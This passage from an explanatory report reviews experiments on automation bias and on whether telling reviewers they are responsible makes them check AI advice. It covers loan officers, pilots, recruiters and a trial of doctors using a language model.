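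The dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so participants picking at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the 15% observed. But they weren't all picking at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who were dishonest with the dial cheated fully, whereas random choice among the six dishonest settings would give a sixth. The results also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories. The effect of a vague goal therefore looks real, but the 15% honesty rate doesn't mean that 85% of people set out to lie.

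The experiment also does not show that people with the dial felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked many exploratory questions about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. In a later dice experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and by their own classification about 25% of these instructions asked for cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. Having to put the request into words seems to restrain people even when they choose the words.

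If a bank manager setting up a loan system has to write "refuse applicants from these postcodes", both she and an auditor can see what she is asking for. If she instead tells the system to "maximise profit" and it learns to refuse the same applicants, she can more easily tell herself that it wasn't her decision.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The officer might keep more of the decision for herself if she had to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Requiring this is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, intuitive acceptance and makes people think. Medicine and aviation used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way long before AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To trust or to think* (2021) and found that it can reduce overreliance.

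According to *AI Watchdog*, asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in tasks with a single decision. But people may dislike having to commit first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the features that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

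Whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's recommendation may plausibly affect how responsible they feel. An officer who has already entered "Approve" when the system shows "Refuse" must change her own decision to follow it, and may feel she has to justify the change to herself. An officer who sees "Refuse" first only has to accept it. But research on forcing functions has mainly measured how much people rely on the AI, not how responsible they feel.

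Later results are mixed. In a study described in *AI Watchdog*, 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking very much. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a bank that used these interventions would find them least effective for the officers who need them most.

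People who have already formed their own view can still follow bad advice. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier findings that people over-rely on AI advice even when it conflicts with their own assessment. In the car-price experiment, for example, participants gave up about one correct initial judgement each. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so participants might have followed even more bad advice if they had not made an initial judgement.

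A pause after the recommendation is a milder alternative. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a ten-second wait between the AI's recommendation and the user's final decision, imposed only when the user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, users instead saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the recommendation, but this delay did not improve their decisions.

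For the loan office, a pause is easier to introduce than a second decision on every file, but it doesn't record what the officer would have decided alone. An initial judgement provides that record, so if her first answer was "Approve" and her final answer is "Refuse", the bank can at least ask what changed her mind.

### Changing only the words

Most of these designs changed what people could do or what information they had. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) came closer to changing only the wording. Its 468 participants chose an AI system for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. They could choose a fully transparent system that was right 75% of the time, a partly transparent one that was right 85% of the time, or a non-transparent one that was right 95% of the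 time. Half the descriptions gave an "accuracy rate", such as 95%, and half gave the equivalent "error rate", 5%.

The wording did not significantly affect which system people chose. It did affect what they thought of it. Those who read about accuracy rated their chosen system 0.17 points more competent on a five-point scale, after allowing for which system they had chosen, and trusted it 0.18 points more. These are small differences, and the wording accounted for only about 1% of the variation in trust. (The study also told some participants that they alone were responsible and must be able to justify their choice, but the apparent effect depended on which inattentive participants the researchers excluded, and they declined to interpret it.)

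The participants were choosing a system to buy, though, not deciding whether to follow its advice on a particular case. Hunsicker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and Song in which people accepted an AI's suggestions more often when told it was accurate 80% of the time than when told it was wrong 20% of the time. People who were told nothing about its accuracy accepted its suggestions most often. Similar wording did not change which system people would buy, but a bank should not assume from this that the wording on its loan screen is harmless.

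None of these experiments compared button labels such as "Approve" and "Decide". The drone experiment changed which actions people could select, and Hunsicker and colleagues changed the description of a system's performance, so neither can show the effect of changing only the label. "Approve" suggests that someone or something has already made the decision, while "Decide" suggests that it is still open. An officer might notice this on her first day but stop reading the button by the end of the week. A bank could test the effect by giving half its loan officers an "Approve" button and the other half a "Decide" button, with the same loan files and options, then asking how responsible they felt and counting the wrong recommendations they caught.

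## Does telling people they are responsible make them check the AI's advice?

Telling people they are responsible does not reliably make them check an automated system's advice. In two experiments, students who were held accountable for their performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. Holding airline pilots accountable in a similar way had no significant effect, and neither did giving a written statement of responsibility to students choosing job applicants. The clearest success came from a demand that told people what they would have to justify, as well as whose decision it was.

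### Accountable for what?

Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, in which participants had to justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, this accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved overall performance.

Kupfer and colleagues, who built on the experiment, report that errors fell when participants were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task.

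The likely reason is that each demand makes different behaviour worthwhile. In a flight simulation like Skitka's, someone who must justify her accuracy needs to know whether the aid is right, and she can find out only by checking the gauges and the map. If she had to justify only her speed, she would do better to press the button as soon as the message appeared. If she had to justify only how well she kept her marker on the moving target, she would watch the target. Overall performance includes accuracy, so having to justify it also gives her a reason to check the gauges and the map.

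A bank can easily make a loan officer accountable for speed instead of for her decisions without meaning to. This happens when her screen reads "You are responsible for this decision" but her manager only asks how many files she closed that week.

Earlier research on people judging other people gave Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reason to expect an effect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found in the 1980s that people who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to whatever they had learned first. Cummings considers the habit of favouring early information similar to automation bias. A loan officer who sees "Refuse" at the top of the screen might let that influence how she reads the rest of the file, unless she expects someone to ask her about it.

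Two abstracts from 1996 make the result for students look less certain. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also compare people by how accountable they thought they were. These students may be the same ones as in the 2000 paper. If so, the early reports grouped them by how accountable they felt, which is weaker evidence about instructions than grouping them by what the experimenters told them.

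The experimenter's presence may have contributed too. In a later thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) points out that the researcher in earlier accountability studies acted as an authority figure and stayed in the room. When a line of text appears on a loan screen, no such person is present unless the bank provides one.

### The pilots who felt accountable

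In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. The experimenters varied how accountable they made the pilots, but this did not significantly affect performance.

The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis and found that pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and were less likely to make errors. This does not establish that an instruction would work if it made people feel accountable.

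However, some pilots are probably more careful than others, and careful pilots may feel accountable and check their instruments whatever anyone tells them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of pilots are careful. They feel accountable and check 80% of the automation's messages, while the rest do not feel accountable and check 40%. If an experimenter tells half of each group that they are accountable and this changes nobody's behaviour, the pilots who were told and those who were not will both check 56% of messages on average. Pilots who feel accountable will still check twice as often as those who do not.

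Checking could also make pilots feel responsible. A pilot who has just caught a false warning by comparing two instruments has good reason to say that he took responsibility for the flight. Pilots' memories of their decisions were also not fully reliable, because they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

The demands that the experimenters imposed made no significant difference, and only those demands can show whether imposing accountability works. This doesn't prove that such demands never work. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to regulators, and in real flights their own lives depend on the result, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. A loan officer whose supervisor regularly reads a sample of her files may be in a similar position. The same demand might have more effect on a new employee who has never had to explain a decision.

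### A prompt to verify

An employer could tell people to check the AI's advice without mentioning responsibility. Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment that tried this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Each person or pair flew four simulated flights with an aid that missed six events and gave six faulty directives, as in the first NASA experiment.

During training, the experimenters told one group of students that they could verify the aid's directives, and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must verify the directives because people tend to rely too much on such aids, and described the omission and commission errors that result. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every directive.

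| Training | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| "You must verify", with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, and the group that received it did significantly better than the group that only had to verify. Neither the duty to verify alone nor the on-screen prompt significantly reduced errors. The prompt's failure is unsurprising, because it appeared with both correct and incorrect directives and so didn't help students tell which ones to doubt. A line such as "Please check before confirming" on every loan file has the same weakness.

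None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A faulty directive gives people something to check, but when the aid misses an event, nothing appears on the screen, not even the word "Verify". Students had to keep watching the gauges without a reminder to catch these events. The loan officer has the same difficulty with a forged payslip that the system has not flagged.

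The experimenters told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring the system, yet pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. If two people each overlooked half the faults independently, both would overlook only a quarter of them, so one would expect pairs to do much better. Diffusion of responsibility may explain why they didn't. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which left less attention for the gauges. A bank that requires a second officer to sign each refusal may get a similar result if that officer also has other files to finish.

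The study was small and, judging by the spread of the scores, could easily have missed a reduction of less than about one error across the six opportunities as a result of the prompt. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published the crew study in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), so the NASA report and the article count as one experiment.

### An aid that is often wrong

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found that accountability helped when the automated aid was poor. In a simulated combat identification task, 52 undergraduates had to tell friendly forces from enemies using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The experimenters made some of them accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

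Accountability could have closed the gap by making people with the 60% aid more careful, or by making people with the 80% aid do worse, for instance because they rejected more of its correct advice. The groups were also small, at about 13 people each if the experimenters divided them evenly, so a real difference could easily fail to show up. The result is promising but hard to apply to a bank, which would probably not buy a system that was wrong on four files out of ten.

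Wilkins tested whether people behave differently when they expect to explain themselves but nobody is watching. Forty participants played a resource-management game with an automated partner. He told half that they would have an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to report the same experiment, people who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the AI partner and took more time.

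Wilkins measured accountability by asking participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how prepared they were to justify their decisions. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly. But someone can feel prepared because she has thought hard or because the game was easy, so the question may have missed a real difference in how accountable people felt.

This experiment shows that an announced interview can change behaviour, but sharing resources with a partner is not the same as checking its advice. The contrast between the groups is also starker than any an employer could create, because loan officers know that the bank records their decisions and so never work under the control group's conditions. Wilkins compared 11 measures and found significant differences in three. With that many comparisons, one of the three could plausibly be due to chance.

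### The responsibility text on a recruitment screen

Kupfer and colleagues came closest to testing the sentence on the loan screen. Their 93 participants each completed two selection tasks of up to ten minutes. In each task, they chose five of ten applicants for a management job, using a dashboard that rated their suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

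The first screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords. To find the errors, participants had to open pages about individual applicants, which led to more detailed pages. A third level contained transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personality.

All three groups read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read a responsibility text, which said "You are responsible for the selection decision" and told participants that they had a legal duty to verify and would be asked questions afterwards. Another group read a warning that AI had produced the ratings and that earlier studies had found errors in similar systems. The warning also told participants to check all relevant information before deciding.

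| Measure | Basic description only (28 people) | With responsibility text (32) | With warning about errors (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
| Said they checked because errors might occur (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.03 |
| Detail pages visited, first task | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detail pages visited, second task | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
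| Transcript pages visited, second task | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Correct applicants chosen, first task (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Correct applicants chosen, second task (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The responsibility text did not significantly increase checking on any measure. The warning did on some, but less consistently than the page counts suggest. The researchers recorded time, clicks and pages visited at three levels of detail in two tasks, and the warned group differed significantly from the control group on four of these 18 comparisons. Three of the four concerned the transcripts in the second task, where the planted errors could not be found. The fourth was in the first task, where the warned group visited more detail pages. However, they spent only about two minutes on the main pages about each applicant, compared with nearly four in the control group.

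### How much the missing effect proves

The responsibility text may have had an effect. People who read it opened an average of 2.15 more detail pages than the control group in the first task. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, so the true effect could have been as large as the 6.9 extra pages in the warned group.

The experiment also did not firmly establish that the warning works better than the responsibility text. The researchers compared each message with the control group. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that participants who saw the warning viewed an average of 4.7 more detail pages in the first task than those who saw the responsibility text, with an interval from about 0.6 fewer to 10 more. The warning looks like the better choice, but a larger experiment could still find little difference between them.

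The lack of improvement in selections is even less informative. Participants in every group chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so they had little room to improve. People who visited more detail pages chose better in the first task (a correlation of 0.49). If extra pages improved choices at the rate this correlation implies, the warning would have added only about 0.25 correct applicants per person. Warned participants chose 0.29 more correct applicants than the control group in the first task and slightly fewer in the second. A sample of this size can't reliably detect such small differences. The correlation also has the same problem as the pilots' result, because careful people may both open more pages and choose better.

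Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the control group may already have felt responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had found responsibility difficult to vary in experiments because participants expect the experimenter to evaluate them. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, participants sat in a university computer room and knew they were taking part in research. If that made the control group check more carefully, the responsibility text had less room to increase checking. An employee at the end of a long day may be much less careful without a reminder. The researchers did not measure whether participants expected to be evaluated, so this remains a possible explanation.

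The responsibility text may also have held participants accountable for the wrong thing. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier findings that people perform better when they are accountable for how they decide, but not when they are accountable for the outcome. "You are responsible for the selection decision" could mean either. The text also said that participants would be asked about their reasoning, but not who would ask or what would happen if their answers were poor, and in the end nobody asked.

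### Feeling responsible without checking more

The wording of the question may explain some of the gap between feeling and behaviour in the recruitment experiment. Participants rated how much they agreed that they had checked because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR", the EU data protection law, which only the responsibility text had mentioned. Someone who remembered reading about the law could agree more strongly without feeling any more responsible than the others.

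The statement also combines a feeling with a claim about behaviour. A participant who felt entirely responsible but had checked nothing could reasonably disagree with it, while one who had checked a single applicant might agree. To show the gap properly, the researchers would have had to ask about responsibility alone and compare the answers with the software's record of each person's visits.

Still, a real gap would make sense, because feeling responsible gives people a motive to avoid mistakes but no evidence that one is likely. Suppose the loan officer needs five minutes to check a file and would find any error. If she believes the system is wrong on one file in 200, she can expect to spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error she finds, compared with an hour and 40 minutes if she believes it is wrong on one file in 20.

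Telling a reviewer that she is responsible may make her care more about finding errors, and warning her about errors may make her expect more of them. If she thinks errors almost never happen, caring more about them gives her little extra reason to check. She can feel fully responsible for a refusal and still confirm it within seconds, because she believes that following the system is the responsible thing to do.

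Several of the results fit this explanation. Accountability helped in Shah and Bliss's experiment, where the worse aid was wrong 40% of the time. In the crew study, explaining automation bias helped, but a duty to verify alone did not. In the first of Skitka's flight experiments, students who estimated that the aid gave more faulty directives tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). The report's discussion gives the opposite interpretation, that students who thought the aid was reliable followed fewer faulty directives, but this contradicts the sign of the correlation in its table. The correlation could partly reflect hindsight, because students who noticed more faulty directives would estimate that there had been more.

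The pilots' results fit this explanation less well, since accountability made no significant difference to them even though the scenarios contained real errors. Perhaps they already felt accountable, or perhaps they didn't expect the automation to fail. Kupfer and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the explanation is right, because no group read both messages. If it is right, people told both that the system makes errors and that they must answer for missing them should check more than people told only one of the two.

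Such a warning should be specific. "This system may make errors" is true of every system, and an officer who has confirmed hundreds of correct recommendations will soon stop believing it matters. "The system misread the income on about one file in 30 last month, usually where the applicant had two jobs" shows her how often to expect an error and where to look. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating warnings regularly, and suggest that employers could plant errors in the system and point out those that staff miss. Students in earlier experiments relied less on a system after seeing it fail in training. A bank would need to handle planted errors carefully, because it could refuse a real applicant if nobody caught one.

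BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes relatively few new studies on reducing automation bias and says that earlier attempts had limited or mixed success. None of the experiments above used a language model, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Such reasons could make a reviewer less inclined to look for errors, even if she has been told she is responsible.

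Accountability might also affect which advice people question. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe an experiment on people's tendency to follow an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matches their stereotypes. They imposed a form of accountability on randomly selected participants before the decision. Their conference abstract gives no results. This matters for the loan office because an officer who thoroughly checked half her files could still treat applicants unfairly if she checked only the recommendations that surprised her.

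### Checking and then following the advice anyway

Even a message that increases checking may not stop people from following bad advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without looking at readily available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence but follow the system anyway. The article compares the weak form to complacency and says it plausibly involves negligence.

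An instruction to check remedies the weak form. If the loan officer opens the payslip, sees that the income figure is wrong and corrects it, the instruction has worked. But she might see a different figure on the payslip, assume that the system knows something she doesn't, and confirm the refusal. The software would record that she had opened the right page, and by the measures Kupfer and colleagues used, she would count as having checked. Telling her again that she is responsible would not help much. She would need to know that the payslip is the more reliable source and that the bank will back her if she relies on it.

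## Does it matter when the message appears and what it asks for?

The timing of the message and what it asks for probably both matter. Laboratory research suggests that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision. In a recent trial with doctors, those who saw a message whenever they disagreed with the AI made more correct diagnoses, while a general statement that the doctor was responsible made no measurable difference. But the message differed from the statement in several ways, so the trial does not show that timing caused the improvement.

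### What the audience wants, and when people learn of it

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed studies of how accountability affects judgements and choices. They asked when it reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and question their own reasoning when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that:

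- has views they do not know
- cares about accuracy
- is interested in how they reached their judgement, rather than in a particular outcome
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason for asking.

Few demands for accountability meet all these conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He added that for accountability to help, people must respect the audience and not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

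Timing matters because people who have taken a position tend to defend it. In Tetlock's 1983 experiment with evidence from a murder case, accountability reduced the influence of early information only if participants knew beforehand that they would have to justify their view. If they learned this after reading the evidence, they gave too much weight to what came first, like participants who never had to justify their view. On the loan screen, "You are responsible for this decision" sits above the button, so the officer reads it after she has seen the recommendation, "Refuse". The same sentence in her training materials comes early enough, but she may have forgotten it by the hundredth file. The best place for it may be the page that opens each file, before the recommendation appears.

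The audience's views matter because people who know what an audience wants can supply it, which psychologists call the acceptability heuristic. People who do not know what the audience thinks have to imagine a critic's objections, and may find weaknesses in their own reasoning. A loan officer whose manager grumbles about overrides is likely to read "State your reason, which will be reviewed" as a request for a reason to agree with the system. Staff using the Home Office's IPIC tool may take a similar hint, since they have to explain their decision only when they reject its recommendation.

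A bank can't easily hide its preferences from its own staff. It could make them harder to guess by asking officers to explain a random sample of decisions, acceptances as well as overrides, to someone who has no stake in the system's success. That person would also need to know enough about lending to recognise a poor reason. Otherwise officers would soon learn which plausible explanations are enough to satisfy them.

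Lerner and Tetlock's conditions may help, but they don't guarantee an effect. Kupfer and colleagues' responsibility text came before the decision and mentioned questions about reasoning, yet it did not significantly increase checking. Perhaps it needed to say more about who would ask. But Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on human judgement in general, and most of the studies did not give people a machine's answer to accept.

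### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Many experiments support the preference for process over outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who had to justify how they decided searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities more realistically, and were less inclined to put more money into a failing project just because they had already spent a lot on it.

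Researchers have offered two main explanations. The first is that people who answer only for outcomes may become so anxious that their thinking turns rigid, whereas people who answer for their methods know they are safe if the methods were sound. The second is that people who are asked about their process learn what to do. A loan officer who reads "We will review your default rate" knows she has to make good decisions but not how to make them, whereas if she reads "Name the document you used to confirm the applicant's income", she knows to check the payslip.

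Patil and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants answering for their process did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they had to look for the most defensible one, which encouraged balanced thinking. Banks, hospitals and government offices usually have a written procedure, and an officer can satisfy her supervisor by following it, even if it is poor. If a bank's procedure requires officers to consult the AI recommendation, accepting that recommendation counts as good process.

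The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways unrelated to process and outcome. Participants answering for their process usually expected an interview about how they decided, which suggested that the researchers valued their thinking. Many of those answering for outcomes merely earned a bonus for correct answers. Patil and colleagues think this difference in respect could explain part of the benefit.

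The effect of outcome accountability also depends on the kind of task. In one experiment, being accountable for outcomes lowered performance on simple tasks that called for step-by-step analysis, but raised it on tasks where people had to judge a pattern as a whole. Checking an income figure against a payslip is a step-by-step task, while deciding whether a new restaurant is likely to survive may be closer to judging a whole pattern. In another experiment, people accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them, and looked for something better. A loan officer judged on outcomes might similarly try to make better decisions than the AI system, which would help only if she succeeded.

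Outcome accountability also encourages people to manipulate the measure. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) give the example of managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, at a cost to the company. A loan officer whose bonus depended on her default rate could lower it just by refusing every doubtful applicant.

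Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that process accountability turns into ritual, with analysts spending their effort on convincing superiors of their rigour instead of on understanding the world. For example, an officer might write "Reviewed income, debts and history; consistent with recommendation" on every file, and a reader could not tell from this whether she had opened the payslip.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also less favourable to process accountability. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned participants, those held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts were more accurate than those held accountable for how they reached them, and the difference grew over time. However, these forecasters regularly found out whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to see a default.

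For reviewers who get so little feedback, it is probably most practical to ask a specific question about process and also check accuracy. The bank could have an experienced officer compare a random sample of files, including refusals, with the original documents. It would then learn whether the income figure was right without waiting for anyone to default. Tetlock and Mellers discuss mixed systems like this, which give weight to both method and accuracy, but they give no universal ratio because the right balance depends on the work.

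### A change of one or two words

Patil and colleagues draw on a review of accountability experiments to show that small changes in wording can alter what a demand for reasons conveys. "We ask that you explain how you reached your conclusions" is a polite request, while "You will be required to explain how you reached your conclusions" is an order. Asking people to "justify" or "defend" their views sounds accusatory, but asking them to "help us to understand" sounds curious. A small change can also suggest a different reader, such as a friendly colleague, a neutral expert or a member of a rival team.

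These differences could easily matter on the loan screen. Consider three versions of a question to an officer who has just overridden a refusal:

| Wording | What she may infer about her reader | What she may do |
|---|---|---|
| "Justify your departure from the recommendation" | The reader thinks the system was right | Defend herself, or change her answer |
| "Explain your decision" | The reader wants an account, whichever way she decided | Give her main reason |
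| "What did you see in the file that the system may have missed?" | The reader thinks the system can be wrong | Look for evidence the system lacked |

The third version is also biased, because it assumes that an override needs new evidence, when sometimes the system had all the facts and weighted them badly. Patil and colleagues say that researchers have not fully investigated how such signals affect decisions, so the inferences in the table are guesses that a bank would have to test.

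### The trial with 96 doctors

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared three messages about responsibility. Liu and Wu recruited 105 licensed hospital doctors through a Chinese online research platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96, with 24 in each of four groups.

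Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. Two clinical experts had judged five of them easy and five difficult. The doctor first entered a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 7. She then saw a diagnosis and reasons from the language model GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses agreed, she went on to the next case. If they differed, the system asked whether she wanted to change hers, and she rated her confidence again.

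The trial's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, describes what each group read without quoting it. The control group read nothing about responsibility. The "full responsibility" group read throughout the task that the doctor alone was responsible for the final decision, whether or not AI was involved. The "equal responsibility" group read that the doctor and the AI system shared responsibility equally. In the "dynamic responsibility" group, when a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, a prompt appeared with instructions to verify the information actively and take responsibility for the final decision.

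| Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses, out of 240 | Accuracy | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 142 | 59.2% | |
| The doctor is solely responsible | 143 | 59.6% | 0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| The doctor and the AI share responsibility equally | 119 | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Verify and take responsibility, shown on disagreement | 172 | 71.7% | 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

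The counts are calculated from the reported averages. The statement of full responsibility coincided with one extra correct diagnosis among 240. The prompt on disagreement coincided with 30 more, or slightly over one per doctor. The equal-responsibility group got 23 fewer right than the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The benefit of the prompt is unlikely to be due to chance, because its p-value of 0.004 would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing three messages with the control group. The finding of no difference for full responsibility is quite uncertain, because the interval includes an improvement of almost ten points. A rough calculation from the spread of scores suggests that, with groups of 24, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

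### Why the prompt may have worked

The prompt has one clear advantage over the general statement: it appears when a doctor and an AI system give different diagnoses. At least one of them must then be wrong, so checking is most likely to catch an error. The unsuccessful "Verify" prompt in Skitka's crew study, by contrast, appeared with every directive. People may also take longer to start ignoring a prompt that appears less often, although Liu and Wu acknowledge that doctors could tire of this one.

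It is less clear which part of the prompt helped. The prompt named the doctor's responsibility, told her to verify and appeared at the moment of disagreement. According to the protocol, her group also saw how confident the AI was. Liu and Wu's article does not mention this and says that the groups differed only in how they allocated responsibility. Knowing that the AI was unsure could help a doctor decide when to follow it, even without any mention of responsibility.

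The system asked everyone who disagreed with the AI, including the control group, a neutral question at the same moment: whether they wanted to change their diagnosis. A pause alone can't explain the improvement. But no group saw "Please verify this diagnosis" without a mention of responsibility, and no group saw "You are solely responsible" only when they disagreed with the AI. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the message's timing from that of its content.

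A better trial would show all the doctors the same information about the AI and vary the message's wording and when it appears. Half would read an instruction to verify, and the other half would read the same instruction with a sentence about responsibility. Within each half, some doctors would see the message on every case and the others only in cases of disagreement. The trial would need roughly 160 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups.

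Liu and Wu suggest that equal responsibility may have led doctors to leave part of the thinking to the AI, as in diffusion of responsibility. They acknowledge that this explanation is unproven, and they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. They did ask doctors how much credit they gave themselves for the diagnoses. Doctors in the dynamic and equal groups took less credit than those in the control and full-responsibility groups. Credit is not the same as responsibility, but these answers give little reason to think that the prompt worked by making doctors see the diagnoses as more their own.

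Doctors who saw the prompt also found the task less demanding than the control group did, which is odd if the prompt made them check more. According to ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's entry in a registry of clinical studies, the whole session took about ten minutes. That leaves less than a minute for each case, including the AI's reasons and the ratings. In that time, doctors told to "verify" could have done little more than reread the case.

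### Changing more answers, with opposite results

Doctors in both the dynamic and the equal groups agreed with the AI more, and revised their diagnoses more, than doctors in the control group. The most puzzling result is that the dynamic group finished 12.5 points above the control group, while the equal group finished 9.6 points below it.

GPT-5.2 was plausibly right on nearly every case, since the questions came from a licensing examination. If so, doctors who moved towards its answers more often should have become more accurate, whatever they had read about responsibility, and the equal group's low score would be hard to explain. The results make more sense if GPT-5.2 was often wrong, but then the doctors who saw the prompt must have been much better at telling its good advice from its bad.

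Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right. They also do not say how many revisions corrected an error and how many introduced one, which would show whether the prompt improved doctors' judgement or only made them more willing to follow good advice. The four groups' first diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy, but with so few doctors, one group could have started several points ahead by chance. Because the main comparison uses only final accuracy, this difference would look like an effect of the message.

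The revisions also fit poorly with Lerner and Tetlock's account of timing, in which people become defensive once they have committed to an answer. The prompt appeared after doctors had committed to a diagnosis, yet those who saw it changed their answers more often. One possible reason is that it asked them to verify the case. A demand to justify their first answer might have made them cling to it. They had also read a statement about responsibility before they started, so the prompt was not the first they had heard of it.

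### A confidence score that does not fit its formula

The trial's second main result is about calibration, the match between doctors' confidence and how often they were right. Liu and Wu define it as the absolute difference between confidence, rescaled to 0 to 1, and accuracy, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. They report 0.150 for the control group, 0.193 for full responsibility, 0.383 for equal responsibility and 0.040 for the dynamic group.

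The last figure is almost impossible if the researchers calculated the difference case by case, as the definition implies. The dynamic group was wrong on 28.3% of cases. If its doctors had been completely confident every time, their average gap would have been 0.283. To bring it down to 0.040, they would have needed full confidence in every correct diagnosis and an average confidence rating below 2 out of 7 across the wrong ones. Doctors who doubted their answers that much would have been very unlikely to submit them.

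The figures fit much better if Liu and Wu subtracted each doctor's average accuracy from her average confidence. Average confidence would then have been about 0.76 in the dynamic group and 0.74 in the control group, so the prompt would have hardly changed it, and the gap would have shrunk because more diagnoses were correct. The equal-responsibility group would have been the most confident, at about 0.88, even though half its diagnoses were wrong.

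A difference of averages is also a much weaker measure. A doctor who is right on seven cases out of ten and rates her confidence at 0.7 every time gets a perfect score, even though she can't tell which three diagnoses are wrong. She would need to know that to decide when to order another test or ask a colleague.

### How far to trust the trial

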